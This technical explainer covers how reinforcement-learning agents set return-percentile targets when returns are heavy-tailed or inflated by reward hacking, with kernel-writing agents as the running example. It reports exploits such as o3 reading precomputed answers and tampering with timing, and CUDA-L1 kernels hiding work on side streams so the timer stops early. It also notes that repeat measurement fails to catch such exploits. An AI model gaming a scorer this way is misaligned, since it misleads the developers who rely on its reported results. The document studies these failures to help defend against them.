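# Estimating return percentile targets when returns may be heavy-tailed or hacked

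## A target set from past returns and one hacked episode

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it try a task many times and adjusting it according to the score each attempt earns. Agents usually pursue the highest score they can get, but some instead aim to reach or beat a percentile of their own recent scores, which is the level that a chosen share of those scores fell below. This target is easy to find when the scores stay within a modest range. It is harder to find when a few scores are enormous, and harder still when an enormous score came from a fault in the scoring.

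Suppose an agent writes kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics chip. An episode is one attempt, from reading the problem to submitting a kernel. The designers' scoring code gives reward either at each step or, as here, only at the end, and the return is the total reward over the episode. If the reward is the speedup over a reference program, a kernel that runs four times as fast gets a return of 4. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing what to do next. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) defines a policy as a map from the current situation and whatever the agent has in memory to a probability for each possible action. Because chance is involved, the same policy can get a return of 3 on one attempt and 5 on the next, so its returns have a distribution, from which percentiles can be calculated.

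An exploit, which most researchers call reward hacking, is a behaviour that earns reward through a flaw in how the scoring code measures success. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a case in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's model o3 for a fast kernel. The program o3 wrote looked up the answer that the scoring system had already computed and interfered with the timing, so it appeared to run almost infinitely fast. Kernel writing seems prone to exploits. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for kernel-writing agents, lists some that hide work from the timer, some that store an answer and reuse it on later runs, and some that tamper with the measuring environment. An episode is hacked if its return came from an exploit and clean otherwise. The hacked share, h, is the fraction of episodes in the record that are hacked.

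The target is normally set from a short window of recent episodes, because agents change as they learn and old returns are a poor measure of their present ability. *Ranked Reward* (Laterre, Cohen and colleagues, 2018), for example, used a window of 250 games.

The percentile (or quantile) at p is the value below which a share p of returns falls. Its true value, Q(p), belongs to the distribution of returns that the policy would produce over an endless run of episodes. The agent has only a window of returns, so it has to estimate Q(p). The simplest way is to sort those returns and take the one at the right rank, which is called an order statistic. In a window of 100, X(1) is the smallest return, X(100) is the largest, and X(90) estimates the 90th percentile. Some software averages neighbouring ranks, which makes a small difference.

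### Why aim at a percentile and not at the maximum

The idea of aiming for a good enough result is older than reinforcement learning. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon argued that people facing complicated choices lack the information and computing power to find the best option. One of his examples is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 or more as satisfactory and anything less as unsatisfactory. Simon called this dividing line the aspiration level, a term from psychology. His main reply to the objection that $25,000 is better than $16,000, even if both are satisfactory, was that offers may come one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Working out the best aspiration level would take practically complete knowledge of the offers to come. A seller without that knowledge starts with a high level,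 watches what people offer, and adjusts the level until an offer meets it.

That last procedure is similar to computing a target from past returns. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) described this mode of choice, which he had named satisficing, and noted that aspiration levels change with experience, rising where good alternatives are plentiful and falling where they are scarce. A percentile of recent returns makes this principle an exact rule. As the agent improves, the window fills with better returns and the target goes up. The target also stays within reach, since about one recent attempt in ten has already passed the 90th percentile, whereas only one attempt has reached the maximum. Other ways of adjusting aspiration levels can be unstable. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (Wall, 2021) simulated managers who adjusted their levels as Simon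 suggested, and the levels oscillated and sometimes went negative when the managers' decisions depended heavily on one another.

Simon's argument was about limited computing power. AI safety researchers favour modest goals for a different reason. They hope that an agent with less to gain from extreme results will have less reason to exploit flaws. Dima and colleagues write that searching for the highest total tends to find unintended ways of scoring, often through extreme or nonsensical actions. Their agents instead aim to bring the expected total into a set of acceptable values. Usually many courses of action will do that, which leaves room to choose among them on grounds of safety. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, which presents the research project behind this work, gives the same motive and says that the project was still exploratory and had no clear conclusions.

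Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a related method, the quantilizer. It takes an ordinary distribution of actions, such as what a human would be likely to do, ranks the actions by expected value, and picks at random from, say, the top tenth. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced the work, the expected cost of doing this is at most ten times that of picking from the whole distribution. A quantilizer applies the percentile to possible actions, not to the agent's past returns, so the guarantee does not automatically apply to a return target.

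The usefulness of a modest goal depends on whether it rules out results that are too good. The goal "earn at least 3" removes the incentive to go from 3 to 10,000, but an agent that finds an exploit easier than honest work can still meet the goal by exploiting. MIRI mentions a more elaborate version of this worry, that a satisficing agent might build a maximiser because maximising is such an effective way to satisfice. The goal "earn between 3 and 4" at least excludes a return of 10,000.

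Some indirect evidence suggests that attainable goals reduce hacking. *Kevin* (2025), an account of training language models to write kernels, reports frequent hacking by smaller models and attributes it to tasks beyond their ability. The developers switched to a more capable model partly for this reason. That model still cut corners on some tasks, speeding up trivial operations and leaving the compute-heavy ones unchanged.

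### The running example

Suppose the window holds 100 past episodes, and clean returns follow a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and tail exponent α = 2. For any x ≥ 1, the chance that a clean return exceeds x is then x^(−α) = 1/x², so doubling x cuts the chance to a quarter. This chance falls more slowly than it would under a normal distribution, so occasional large returns are expected even without hacking.

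The true percentiles follow in one step. A share 1 − p of returns lies above Q(p), so 1/Q(p)² = 1 − p, and

Q(p) = 1/√(1 − p).

For the 90th percentile, this gives 1/√0.1, or 3.16. The 95th is 4.47, the 99th is 10, and the 99.9th is 31.6. The true mean of a Pareto distribution is α/(α − 1), which is 2 here.

Now the agent stumbles on an exploit, and one episode returns 10,000. It enters the window and the oldest clean episode drops out. The remaining 99 clean returns sum to roughly 198, so the new mean is (198 + 10,000)/100, or about 102. The maximum becomes 10,000. The sorted list gains one value at the top and loses one below it, so X(90) either stays the same or takes the old value of X(91), which typically moves it from about 3.1 to about 3.3.

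| Statistic | Clean window | After one hacked episode |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | about 2 | about 102 |
| Maximum | typically around 12 | 10,000 |
| X(90) | about 3.1 | about 3.3 |

The size of the hacked return doesn't affect the last row. X(90) would be the same if that return were 100 or a billion.

A clean return beats 102 about once in 10,400 episodes and beats 10,000 about once in a hundred million, so with either number as the target, clean episodes almost never succeed. Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi (2026), in *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, studied a simple learner that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and compares each with a fixed satisfaction level. When they set the level out of reach, the learner's exploration never settled, and adjusting the level in response to evidence reduced its losses. Their simulations contained no exploits. In the running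 example, the exploit does meet the inflated target, and a learner that keeps exploring is likely to find it again.

The figure of 10,000 is a round number, but real returns come within a factor of ten of it. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) describes early runs in which an exploit produced reported speedups of more than 1,000 times. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) reports an apparently legitimate speedup of 1,062 times, in a set of 209 problems where the median was 3.78. An agent looking only at the size of the return could not tell these two cases apart.

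### Three choices

Someone designing such an agent has to decide which percentile to aim at, how to estimate it, and what the agent should do with the estimate. People tend to discuss these decisions together, but they are easy to separate.

A higher percentile sets a more ambitious target but leaves less data to estimate it from. In the running example, the 99.9th percentile is ten times as demanding as the 90th. In a window of 100, ten returns lie above X(90) and one lies above X(99). The window would need to hold about 1,000 returns before we could expect one above the 99.9th percentile. Estimates of higher percentiles therefore depend on fewer observations, and these are in the upper tail, where hacked returns also fall.

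The statistical problem is to choose an estimator of Q(0.90). One option is X(90). Another discards the largest returns before estimating the percentile, and a third fits a curve to the upper returns and reads the percentile off it. A good estimator comes close to the true percentile of the clean returns even when some of the data are hacked.

Even if the agent's estimate of the target is exactly right, at 3.16, the effect of the hacked episode depends on how that number is used. If the agent tries to earn a return as near to 3.16 as possible, the hacked episode missed by almost 10,000 and there is no reason to repeat it. If the agent counts every return above 3.16 as a success, as Laterre and colleagues' agent did with its own threshold, the hacked episode counts the same as a clean return of 3.5. If training uses 3.16 as a baseline, it subtracts 3.16 from each return and reinforces the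 behaviour in proportion to the difference, which is 0.34 for the clean 3.5 and 9,997 for the hack. In this last case the bad estimate would have been slightly better, because using the corrupted mean of 102 as the baseline would have reduced the difference for the hack to 9,898.

Using a target badly can undo a good estimate, because the use changes the policy, and the policy produces the window of returns from which the next target is estimated. An agent might pick at random from the episodes above X(90) and copy what it did there. If one of the top ten episodes in the first window is hacked, and copying an exploit reproduces it, about ten of the next 100 episodes will be hacked. If exactly ten are, they fill the top tenth of the second window, and every episode after that is hacked. X(90) is a clean return in both of those windows (in the second, it is the highest of the 90 clean returns),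 but in the third it is 10,000. The step from one per cent hacked to ten matches Taylor's factor of ten, but her bound assumes a fixed ordinary distribution, and this agent replaces the distribution with its own output after every round.

Real training is messier than this, but the first step of the loop does occur. *Kevin* reports that when a model failed to write any correct kernels, the hacked ones were probably the only ones earning positive reward, and training reinforced them disproportionately. The hacked share h can reach 100 per cent, since METR reports one task on which o3 eventually hacked in every run it generated. Those were evaluation runs whose scores did not feed back into training, so they don't show how the model came to hack so often.

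Limiting the size of the reward would help with some of this. *SOL-ExecBench* converts running times into a score between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for matching the baseline program and 1 for reaching the estimated limit of the hardware, and it flags anything faster for inspection. On this scale, no hacked return can raise the mean to 102 or outweigh a clean one by a factor of thousands. But an undetected hack can still rank first, and an agent that copies from its top tenth would go through the same three windows as before.

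## How training methods turn past returns into targets

Reinforcement learning algorithms use numbers computed from past returns in several ways. Some give the agent a specific return to aim for, some count any return above a threshold as good enough, and some learn only from the top few per cent of episodes. Others scale returns by a percentile range. The published tests of these algorithms used games, simulated robots and similar tasks, not exploits, so we have to work out the effect of the hacked episode from the formulas.

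### Asking for a stated return

Most reinforcement learning algorithms treat the return as something to predict or increase. Upside-down reinforcement learning treats it as an instruction. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019), in *Training Agents Using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to follow commands to obtain a return of d in the next k steps. For each action a in state s, their network outputs the probability

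B(a, s, d, k) = P(action = a | state = s, return over the next k steps = d).

For a small record of simple episodes, it would be enough to count the past stretches that began in state s, lasted k steps and earned d, and calculate the share that began with action a. Realistic records have too few exact matches, so a neural network learns to estimate this share instead. It trains on past episodes, each labelled with the return it earned. An episode that earned 3 becomes an example of how to earn 3, even if the agent was aiming for 8. While acting, the agent subtracts each reward from d and each step from k, so the command describes the return still to be earned and the steps left.

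Srivastava and colleagues train the agent to improve by setting targets slightly above its usual returns. After each round of training, they take a fixed number of the highest-return episodes on record, compute the mean M and standard deviation σ of those episodes' returns, and draw each new desired return uniformly from [M, M + σ]. To test the agent, they set the desired return to M.

Suppose the record is the clean window of the running example and the number of episodes is ten. Then M is typically a little over 5, and commands fall between about 5 and 8, a range that contains several past returns. After the hack, the ten best returns are 10,000 and nine clean values that add up to about 50. Now M = 10,050/10 = 1,005 and σ is about 2,998, so commands fall between 1,005 and 4,003. No past return is in that range, since the second-best is typically around 12. The network has to interpolate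 between about 12 and 10,000, and the formula doesn't determine whether it will write an ordinary kernel, use the exploit or do something useless.

The hacked episode would also last longer in this buffer than in a window of recent episodes. Srivastava and colleagues keep the best episodes seen so far, so an episode with a return of 10,000 stays until enough better ones replace it. During tests, they cap the desired return at an estimate of the maximum achievable. A designer who knew that no kernel could exceed 50 without hacking might also cap the desired return at 50 during exploration, but a cap taken from the largest observed return would be 10,000.

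Srivastava and colleagues warn that when training keeps only the best episodes, the agent may not reliably obey commands for low returns, because it sees examples of them only early in training. In a simulated landing task, one agent's returns followed its commands closely, with a correlation of about 0.98, but some agents did not produce very low returns when asked.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, applied a similar idea to a fixed dataset of past episodes, using a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The model reads a sequence of states, actions and returns-to-go, and predicts the next action. The return-to-go at step t is the reward still to come,

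R̂(t) = r(t) + r(t+1) + … + r(T),

where T is the last step. At test time the user supplies the first return-to-go. For two Atari games, Chen and colleagues set it at about the maximum return in the dataset, and for two others at about five times the maximum. They remarked that more principled choices were possible. Asking for very large returns has since become common: *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes it as a standard way of evaluating such models.

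If the dataset contains the hacked episode, a target set at the maximum return is 10,000, and the only example of how to reach it is the exploit. A target above the maximum may also lead to the exploit. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* proves that its own variant, when given a target higher than any return in the dataset, converges on the best policy that the dataset supports. If "best" means the highest recorded reward, that policy is the exploit. Chen and colleagues warned that someone could maliciously design rewards to produce unintended behaviour in a model that acts on desired returns. An accidental flaw in the scoring code would have the same effect.

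A percentile is a more careful way to choose the stated return. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How to Provably Improve Return Conditioned Supervised Learning?*, estimate, for each state, the highest return that the dataset shows to be achievable from there. They compare two estimators. Both choose the value that minimises a total penalty, and both penalise an estimate more for being too low than for being too high. If u is a return minus the estimate, quantile regression uses the penalty

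α|u| when u is positive, and (1 − α)|u| when u is negative.

With α = 0.9, the loss penalizes an estimate that is too low nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, and the total loss is smallest at the 90th percentile. Expectile regression replaces |u| with u², so a return far from the estimate affects it much more. In the running example, the true 0.9 expectile of clean returns is exactly 4. After the hack, the expectile e satisfies 0.9 × (10,000 − e) = 0.1 × (99e − 198), which gives about 835.

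| Rule for choosing the stated return | Clean window | After one hacked episode |
|---|---|---|
| 90th percentile | about 3.1 | about 3.3 |
| 0.9 expectile | about 4 | about 835 |
| Mean to mean plus one standard deviation of the ten best | about 5 to 8 | about 1,005 to 4,003 |
| Maximum | typically around 12 | 10,000 |
| Five times the maximum | typically around 60 | 50,000 |

Liu and colleagues found a similar but smaller effect. Across nine datasets of simulated robot movement, raising α from 0.9 to 0.99 and then 0.999 increased the total score of the quantile version from 559 to 602 and then 623. The expectile version's score rose from 521 to 588, then fell slightly to 586, which they attribute to extreme outliers.

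Their maze experiment also shows a limit of the percentile. When 10 per cent of the episodes showed the route to the goal, the agent learned it with α = 0.95 but not with 0.85. When only 1 per cent showed it, the agent needed α = 0.99, and 0.90 failed. An estimator sensitive enough to find a good route in 1 per cent of episodes can also find an equally rare exploit.

### Accepting anything above a level

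A satisficing learner doesn't try to match a particular return. The learner that Shinriki and colleagues studied scores each option against its satisfaction level S. If it has used option i in n(i) of its N trials so far, with average payoff r̄(i), the option's value is

I(i) = [n(i)/N] × [r̄(i) − S],

and the learner picks the option with the highest value. An option whose average beats S has a positive value, which tends to grow as the learner uses it more, so the learner settles on it. If every option falls short, all the values are negative and the rarely tried options tend to be closest to zero, so the learner keeps going back to them.

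Their main test of an unattainable level used eight options, each paying 1 or 0 with a fixed probability drawn at random between 0 and 1. They ran 1,000 simulations and measured regret, the total expected payoff the learner lost by not always choosing the best option. With the level S fixed at 1.0, which no option's true average could exceed, regret grew linearly. The version with an adjustable level did better and also beat SAT-UCB+, a rival satisficing method.

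The adjustment starts with the option g that has the best average so far and asks how strong the evidence is against each other option j. It computes

S(j) = r̄(g) + [τ/(1 − τ)] × [r̄(g) − r̄(j)], with τ = exp(−n(j) × D(j)).

D(j) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how poorly the payoffs of option j fit the hypothesis that it is as good as g. The new level is either the largest S(j) or the original level, whichever is lower. Suppose the best option has averaged 0.8 and its only rival 0.5. After five trials of the rival, the level is about 0.95, and after twenty it is about 0.80. The level therefore falls towards the best average seen so far as evidence builds up. Shinriki and colleagues prove that regret stays finite for a well-placed fixed level, but they have no such proof for an adjusted one.

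We can apply this rule to the hacked episode by treating honest work and the exploit as two options. Honest work has 99 trials and an average return of 2, and the exploit has one trial and a return of 10,000. With S at 3.16, the true 90th percentile, honest work has a value of 0.99 × (2 − 3.16), or −1.15, and the exploit has a value of about 100. The learner switches to the exploit and keeps using it as long as it works. It would also switch if the exploit returned only 4, which would give the exploit a value of 0.008.

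One problem is that 3.16 is a percentile of single returns, while the learner compares it with averages. Honest work averages 2, which is only the 75th percentile of its own returns, so it never meets the level for long. With S at 1.9, honest work would have a value of 0.099 and the exploit that returns 4 would have 0.021, so the learner would stay with honest work. An attainable level therefore helps against small exploits, but the exploit that returns 10,000 would still have a far higher value than honest work because this rule also rewards the size of the surplus.

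### Learning only from the best episodes

In some problems only the best result matters. Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Symbolic Regression*, trained a network to propose mathematical formulas that fit a set of data, where one excellent formula is worth more than many mediocre ones. Ordinary training improves the average. Their method, the risk-seeking policy gradient, improves the average of the top share ε of each batch and ignores the rest. Let q be the sample percentile at 1 − ε, so that ε = 0.1 makes q the 90th percentile. In a batch of N episodes with returns R(i), the update is

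(1/εN) × the sum, over episodes with R(i) ≥ q, of [R(i) − q] × ∇ log p(i).

Here p(i) is the probability the network assigns to episode i, and ∇ log p(i) is the direction in which to change the network to make that episode more likely. The formula uses the percentile both to select the episodes and as the baseline.

In 100 runs on each of twelve benchmark problems, the method recovered the exact formula 83.6 per cent of the time, against 46.7 per cent for the same system with ordinary training. It sacrificed some average quality. On the problem whose answer was √x, ordinary training ended with a higher average reward across the whole batch but a worse best formula.

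With ε = 0.1, the hacked episode barely moves q, but its weight, R(i) − q, is again about 9,997. The weights of the nine clean episodes in the top ten sum to between 20 and 30, so the hacked episode gets more than 99 per cent of the total weight.

Petersen and colleagues avoided weights this large by squashing their rewards into the range from 0 to 1. Passing the kernel returns through a similar curve, x/(1 + x), would turn a return of 3.3 into 0.77 and a return of 10,000 into 0.9999. The hack would then get a little under 30 per cent of the weight.

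Copying the top tenth with equal weights would reduce its share to 10 per cent. Chen and colleagues compared this method, which they call percentile behaviour cloning, with the Decision Transformer. It did about as well where data were plentiful, but much worse on Atari games with only 1 per cent of the usual data, because discarding 90 per cent of a small dataset leaves too little to learn from. In the game Breakout, for example, copying the top tenth scored 28.5 and the Decision Transformer scored 267.5, on a scale where 100 is a professional player's score.

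### Using a percentile range as a unit

Returns can be a thousand times larger in one task than in another, which makes it hard to use the same settings for both. DreamerV3, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, applied to more than 150 tasks with one set of settings, deals with this by dividing by a percentile range. It learns a model of its environment, simulates short stretches of future experience with that model, and computes a return R for each simulated state. A second network predicts a value v for the same state. The weight that training gives to an action is

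(R − v) / max(1, W),

where W is the 95th percentile of returns minus the 5th, smoothed over time. At each update, the new W is 99 per cent of the old one plus 1 per cent of the latest range. The 1 in the denominator stops the algorithm from magnifying small returns that may be mostly noise.

DreamerV3 scales returns because it also gives the agent a fixed bonus for varying its actions, so that it keeps exploring. If returns are too large, the agent ignores the bonus, and if they are too small, the bonus outweighs them. Hafner and colleagues use percentiles because some returns are outliers, particularly in randomised environments where some episodes offer more reward than others. They say that dividing by the gap between the smallest and largest return would shrink the returns too much and could make the agent settle on a poor policy.

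In the running example, the true 5th and 95th percentiles of clean returns are 1.03 and 4.47, so the range is 3.45. One hack raises the sample range by roughly 0.5, and smoothing adds only a hundredth of that increase at the first update. The same hack raises the gap between the smallest and largest return from about 11 to 9,999. If a clean return is 5 and the prediction was 2, the difference of 3 becomes 0.87 when divided by 3.45, but 0.0003 when divided by 9,999. That is also the size of the coefficient on DreamerV3's exploration bonus, so the agent would learn almost nothing from succeeding without a hack.

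The same division does not limit the weight of the hack, which is about 9,998/3.45, or 2,900. Dividing every difference by the same number leaves their ratios unchanged, so the hack counts about 3,300 times as much as the clean return of 5 whichever range the algorithm uses. Dividing by a robust range keeps the clean returns large enough to learn from, but limiting the hack's influence requires another step, such as capping the weight.

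### Lucky returns and hacked returns

Asking for high returns can fail even without exploits. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) point out in *You Can't Count on Luck* that an episode may have earned its return by chance, in which case copying its actions will not reproduce the result. In their example, an agent chooses once among three actions. One action always gives a reward of 1. The other two are gambles with negative average rewards, and one of these gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. Each action appears in a third of the training data.

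Among the past episodes that earned exactly 1, two-thirds used the safe action and one-third used the gamble. A return-conditioned agent asked for a return of 1 copies those proportions, so it averages (2/3 × 1) + (1/3 × −2.5), or −0.17, although the safe action would earn 1 every time. More data would not help, because the proportions are already exact. Paster and colleagues add that the usual benchmarks hide the problem, because Atari games and simulated robots involve little or no chance. An action sequence that worked once in them will usually work again.

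Their remedy, ESPER, groups episodes by what the agent did, excluding information about how chance turned out, and labels each episode with the average return of its group. On the gambling task, ESPER averaged 1.0, the best possible result, while a Decision Transformer averaged −0.02. On the puzzle game 2048, where the maximum is also 1, ESPER scored 0.81 and the Decision Transformer scored 0.57.

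This remedy would not remove a hack. A kernel that tampers with the timer gets its return because of what the agent did, and will probably get it again. ESPER would put such episodes in a separate group and label them 10,000. It would do more for the clean returns in the running example, which vary only by chance. An honest episode that returned 12 did so by luck, so an agent that copies it will still average 2.

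Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, defends the general practice of copying successful episodes. Suppose each episode either succeeds or fails, and the new policy takes each action as often as successful episodes did in the same situation. Russo proves that this policy can't have a lower success rate than the old one. It is also the solution to a cautious optimisation problem, which seeks the largest estimated improvement within a limit on how far the policy may move, and the data set that limit. In each situation, the relative improvement from changing the choice of action equals the size of the policy change, and both equal

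(variance of the success probability across actions) / (mean success probability)².

Exact success conditioning hardly changes the policy when the choice of action makes little difference to success. With two options that succeed 49.5 and 50.5 per cent of the time, one round of conditioning raises the success rate from 50 to 50.005 per cent. Russo concludes that the method fails by changing the policy too little, rather than by changing it dangerously.

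In the gambling example, if success means a return of exactly 1, the three actions succeed with probabilities 0, 1/2 and 1. The success rate rises from 50 per cent in the data to 83 per cent for the conditioned agent, an improvement of two-thirds, as the formula predicts. The agent got better at earning exactly 1, but Paster and colleagues judged it on average return, which includes the gamble's losses. Russo attributes failures of this kind to a mismatch between the success criterion and the objective, and accepts that a return threshold can create one. In a simulation with 100 options, moderately high thresholds sped up learning because one reliably good option passed them far more often than the rest. Thresholds that were too high favoured volatile options with poor averages, and performance fell.

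An exploit creates a mismatch that no threshold can remove, because the recorded return is wrong. Suppose the agent uses the exploit in 1 per cent of episodes and success means a return above 3.16. The exploit always succeeds and clean episodes succeed a tenth of the time, so after one round of copying the agent uses the exploit in 0.01/(0.01 + 0.099), or about 9 per cent, of episodes. Russo also gives a criterion that matches average return exactly, in which returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and each episode counts as a success with probability equal to its scaled return. If the exploit's return of 10,000 is scaled to 1, an average clean return becomes 0.0002, and one round takes the exploit from 1 per cent of episodes to 98 per cent. The threshold is much safer here because it tracks the recorded returns less closely.

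## Heavy tails and contamination: two sources of an extreme return

When one return is far above the others, the agent may have been lucky at a task where huge returns are rare but possible, or it may have exploited the scoring code. A designer would want an estimate of a high percentile to include a lucky return, which is evidence about how large clean returns can get, but to exclude a hacked return because it gives no information about clean returns.

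### Heavy tails

The tail function of a distribution gives, for each x, the chance that a return exceeds x. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, call a distribution heavy-tailed if

e^(tx) × P(return > x) → ∞ as x → ∞, for every t > 0.

The product keeps growing for every t, however small, only if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. The clean returns in the running example meet this condition because their tail function is 1/x², but normal and exponential distributions do not.

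For a Pareto distribution like this one, the tail index is ξ = 1/α, where α is the tail exponent. A heavier tail has a smaller α and a larger ξ.

Heavy and light tails differ greatly even at moderate values. Returns from an exponential distribution with the same minimum of 1 and the same mean of 2 exceed 12 about once in 60,000 episodes, while returns from the Pareto distribution do so once in 144. Returns above 100 average 101 under the exponential distribution and 200 under the Pareto.

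The k-th moment of the return, the average of its k-th power, is finite only if k is less than the tail exponent α.

| Tail exponent α | Tail index ξ | 90th percentile | 99th percentile | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.67 | 4.64 | 21.5 | 3 | infinite |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.16 | 10 | 2 | infinite |
| 3 | 0.33 | 2.15 | 4.64 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

When α = 3, the mean and variance are finite, but the third moment, which is used to measure skewness, is infinite. When α is 1 or below, even the mean is infinite. Percentiles exist for every α, which is one reason to prefer them as targets.

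When the true variance is infinite, a sample's standard deviation is still finite, but it doesn't settle as data accumulate. With α = 2, the average squared return grows roughly as the logarithm of the number of episodes. Srivastava and colleagues' rule draws its commands from a range one standard deviation wide, so the width of that range would depend on how many clean episodes the agent had seen, even if the agent's ability never changed.

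Kwa and colleagues also mention that with heavy tails, a large total usually comes from one extreme value. If two clean returns add up to more than 100, it is over a thousand times more likely that one of them was close to 100 or above than that both were above 50. We should therefore expect honest work to occasionally produce a single return much larger than the rest of the window.

### Returns with an upper limit

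Strictly speaking, a bounded return cannot be heavy-tailed, because the probability of a return greater than x, multiplied by e^(tx), is zero for every x above the bound. Speedups achieved without hacking are bounded, since no kernel can run faster than the hardware allows.

Kwa and colleagues faced the same problem with language models, which can only produce a finite number of texts of limited length. They call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range. This looser definition is the useful one for a window of 100 episodes. If we removed every clean return above 50 from the running example, we would lose one episode in 2,500 and the 90th percentile would change by less than 0.01.

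The variance would be finite, but it would depend almost entirely on where we put the limit. A limit of 50 gives a standard deviation of 2.0, and a limit of 10,000 gives 3.8. Knowing that returns have a limit doesn't help much with estimates that depend on the variance, unless the limit is close to the agent's usual returns.

### Contamination

A sample is contaminated if a share h of it comes from a different process than the rest. For a record of clean and hacked episodes,

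P(return > x) = (1 − h) × P(clean return > x) + h × P(hacked return > x).

Suppose the exploit in the running example always returns 10,000 and the agent uses it in 1 per cent of episodes. For x between 1 and 10,000, the tail function is 0.99/x² + 0.01. It falls almost as usual up to about x = 10, where the clean and hacked parts are equal, and then stays just above 0.01 until x reaches 10,000. About half of the returns above 10 are hacked, as are 99 per cent of those above 100.

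A pure power law has no such flat stretch, so with enough data we could tell a heavy tail from contamination by the shape of the tail. But a window of 100 episodes would contain about one hacked return, which isn't enough to show that shape.

### One return, two explanations

How suspicious should we be of one large return? The odds that a return of x is hacked are

[h/(1 − h)] × [density of hacked returns at x] / [density of clean returns at x].

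Suppose h is again 0.01, but we don't know what return the exploit produces and consider every order of magnitude between 1 and 10,000 equally likely. The density of hacked returns is then 1/(9.21x), and the density of clean returns is 2/x³. A return of 12 has a 7 per cent chance of being hacked, a return of 43 has an even chance, and a return of 120 has an 89 per cent chance, while a return of 10,000 is almost certainly hacked.

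These figures assume that α is known. If clean returns had a tail exponent of 1.5 instead of 2, a return of 120 would have only a 49 per cent chance of being hacked. The agent has just ten returns in the top tenth of its window to estimate α from, which may be too few to rule out either exponent.

If the return of 120 is clean, it is evidence for a heavier tail, and the estimated 99th percentile should rise from 10 towards the 21.5 that α = 1.5 implies. If it is hacked, the estimate should stay at 10. Treating hacked returns as lucky makes the tail look too heavy and the estimate too high, while discarding lucky returns as hacks has the opposite effect.

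The other difference is that an agent can repeat a hack but not a lucky return. After getting a return of 120 without hacking, it would beat 120 again only about once in 14,400 episodes, no matter which of its actions it repeated.

This distinction is slightly less clear for real kernels, because a legitimate kernel that ran 120 times as fast as the reference will still be fast if we run it again. But its advantage is usually specific to one problem, whereas exploiting a flaw in the timer can inflate the measured speedup on every problem the timer measures.

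### A timing flaw in CUDA-L1

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to speed up code for Nvidia's graphics chips, using the speedup as the reward. They tested the model on KernelBench, a set of 250 problems, each with a reference program.

A graphics chip can work through several queues of instructions, called streams, at once. The timer measured only the main stream, so a program that put its work in another stream could make the timer stop before the work was done. Of the 250 programs, 82 (32.8 per cent) exploited this flaw, and the average speedup over all 250 was about 18. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers, lists the same exploit among the ways models had gamed the test.

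Li and colleagues corrected the timing and published new results.

| Speedup over 250 problems | With the timing flaw | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 1.22 | 1.17 |
| Median | 1.81 | 1.42 |
| 75th percentile | 7.08 | 2.25 |
| Mean | 17.7 | 3.12 |
| Maximum | 449 | 120 |

The median fell by about a fifth and the mean by more than four-fifths. The two columns come from successive versions of the work, so something besides the timer may also have changed.

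The inflated average speedup of 17.7 covers both honest and hacked programs. If the 168 honest programs averaged 3.12, the hacked ones averaged about 48, well below the corrected maximum of 120. A rule that excluded every speedup above 48 would therefore have rejected the best honest kernel and kept many of the hacks.

We can roughly estimate the tail exponent from two percentiles, because in a Pareto tail the 75th percentile is 2^(1/α) times the median. The corrected results give α ≈ 1.5. With that exponent, the chance that at least one of 250 programs exceeds 120 is about 15 per cent, so the maximum is not especially surprising. The uncorrected results give α ≈ 0.5, a tail so heavy that its mean would be infinite. With that exponent, we would expect about eight programs above 449, but the largest speedup was 449. The exploit made the upper half of the results look like a very heavy tail,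 but that tail fits the largest speedups poorly.

Legitimate extreme returns also depend on the hardware. When Li and colleagues ran their corrected kernels on five types of chip, the maximum ranged from 63.7 to 368, while the median stayed between 1.18 and 1.42.

Some large speedups are hard to classify as either honest or hacked. On the *CUDA-L1* discussion page at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, an outside tester reported speedups below 1.5 after retiming five randomly chosen problems. The tester had fixed the timing errors but also removed optional features of the standard software that the reference programs could have used too. The developers replied that they had fixed the timing and added comparisons with those features turned on. Five problems are too small a sample to draw strong conclusions about the other 245.

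A badly chosen problem can also produce an extreme return. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, found that a program could solve some of the original KernelBench problems by filling the output with a constant or leaving out redundant steps. Such a program gives the right answer and doesn't interfere with the timer, but its speedup comes from the flaw in the problem. Tehrani and colleagues removed these problems from their version of the benchmark.

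### What safeguards can detect

Even before they corrected the timer, Li and colleagues checked suspiciously large speedups, because random disturbances sometimes produced false ones. If a speedup was above 3, or more than twice the previous record, they measured it again on another chip of the same type and accepted it only if the two measurements differed by less than 10 per cent.

Measuring an extreme return again helps rule out accidents, which seldom repeat, but an exploit can pass this check because it repeats. The uncorrected kernels kept their apparent advantage even on five other types of chip, with average speedups between 13.9 and 19.0.

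To counter exploits, Li and colleagues added a second model that checks suspicious code, and a database of known hacks for it to consult. They also instructed the model being trained not to store earlier results or change the size of the problem, because it had learned to do both. In their experience, designers discover such hacks only during training, which suggests that a list of forbidden tricks will usually be incomplete.

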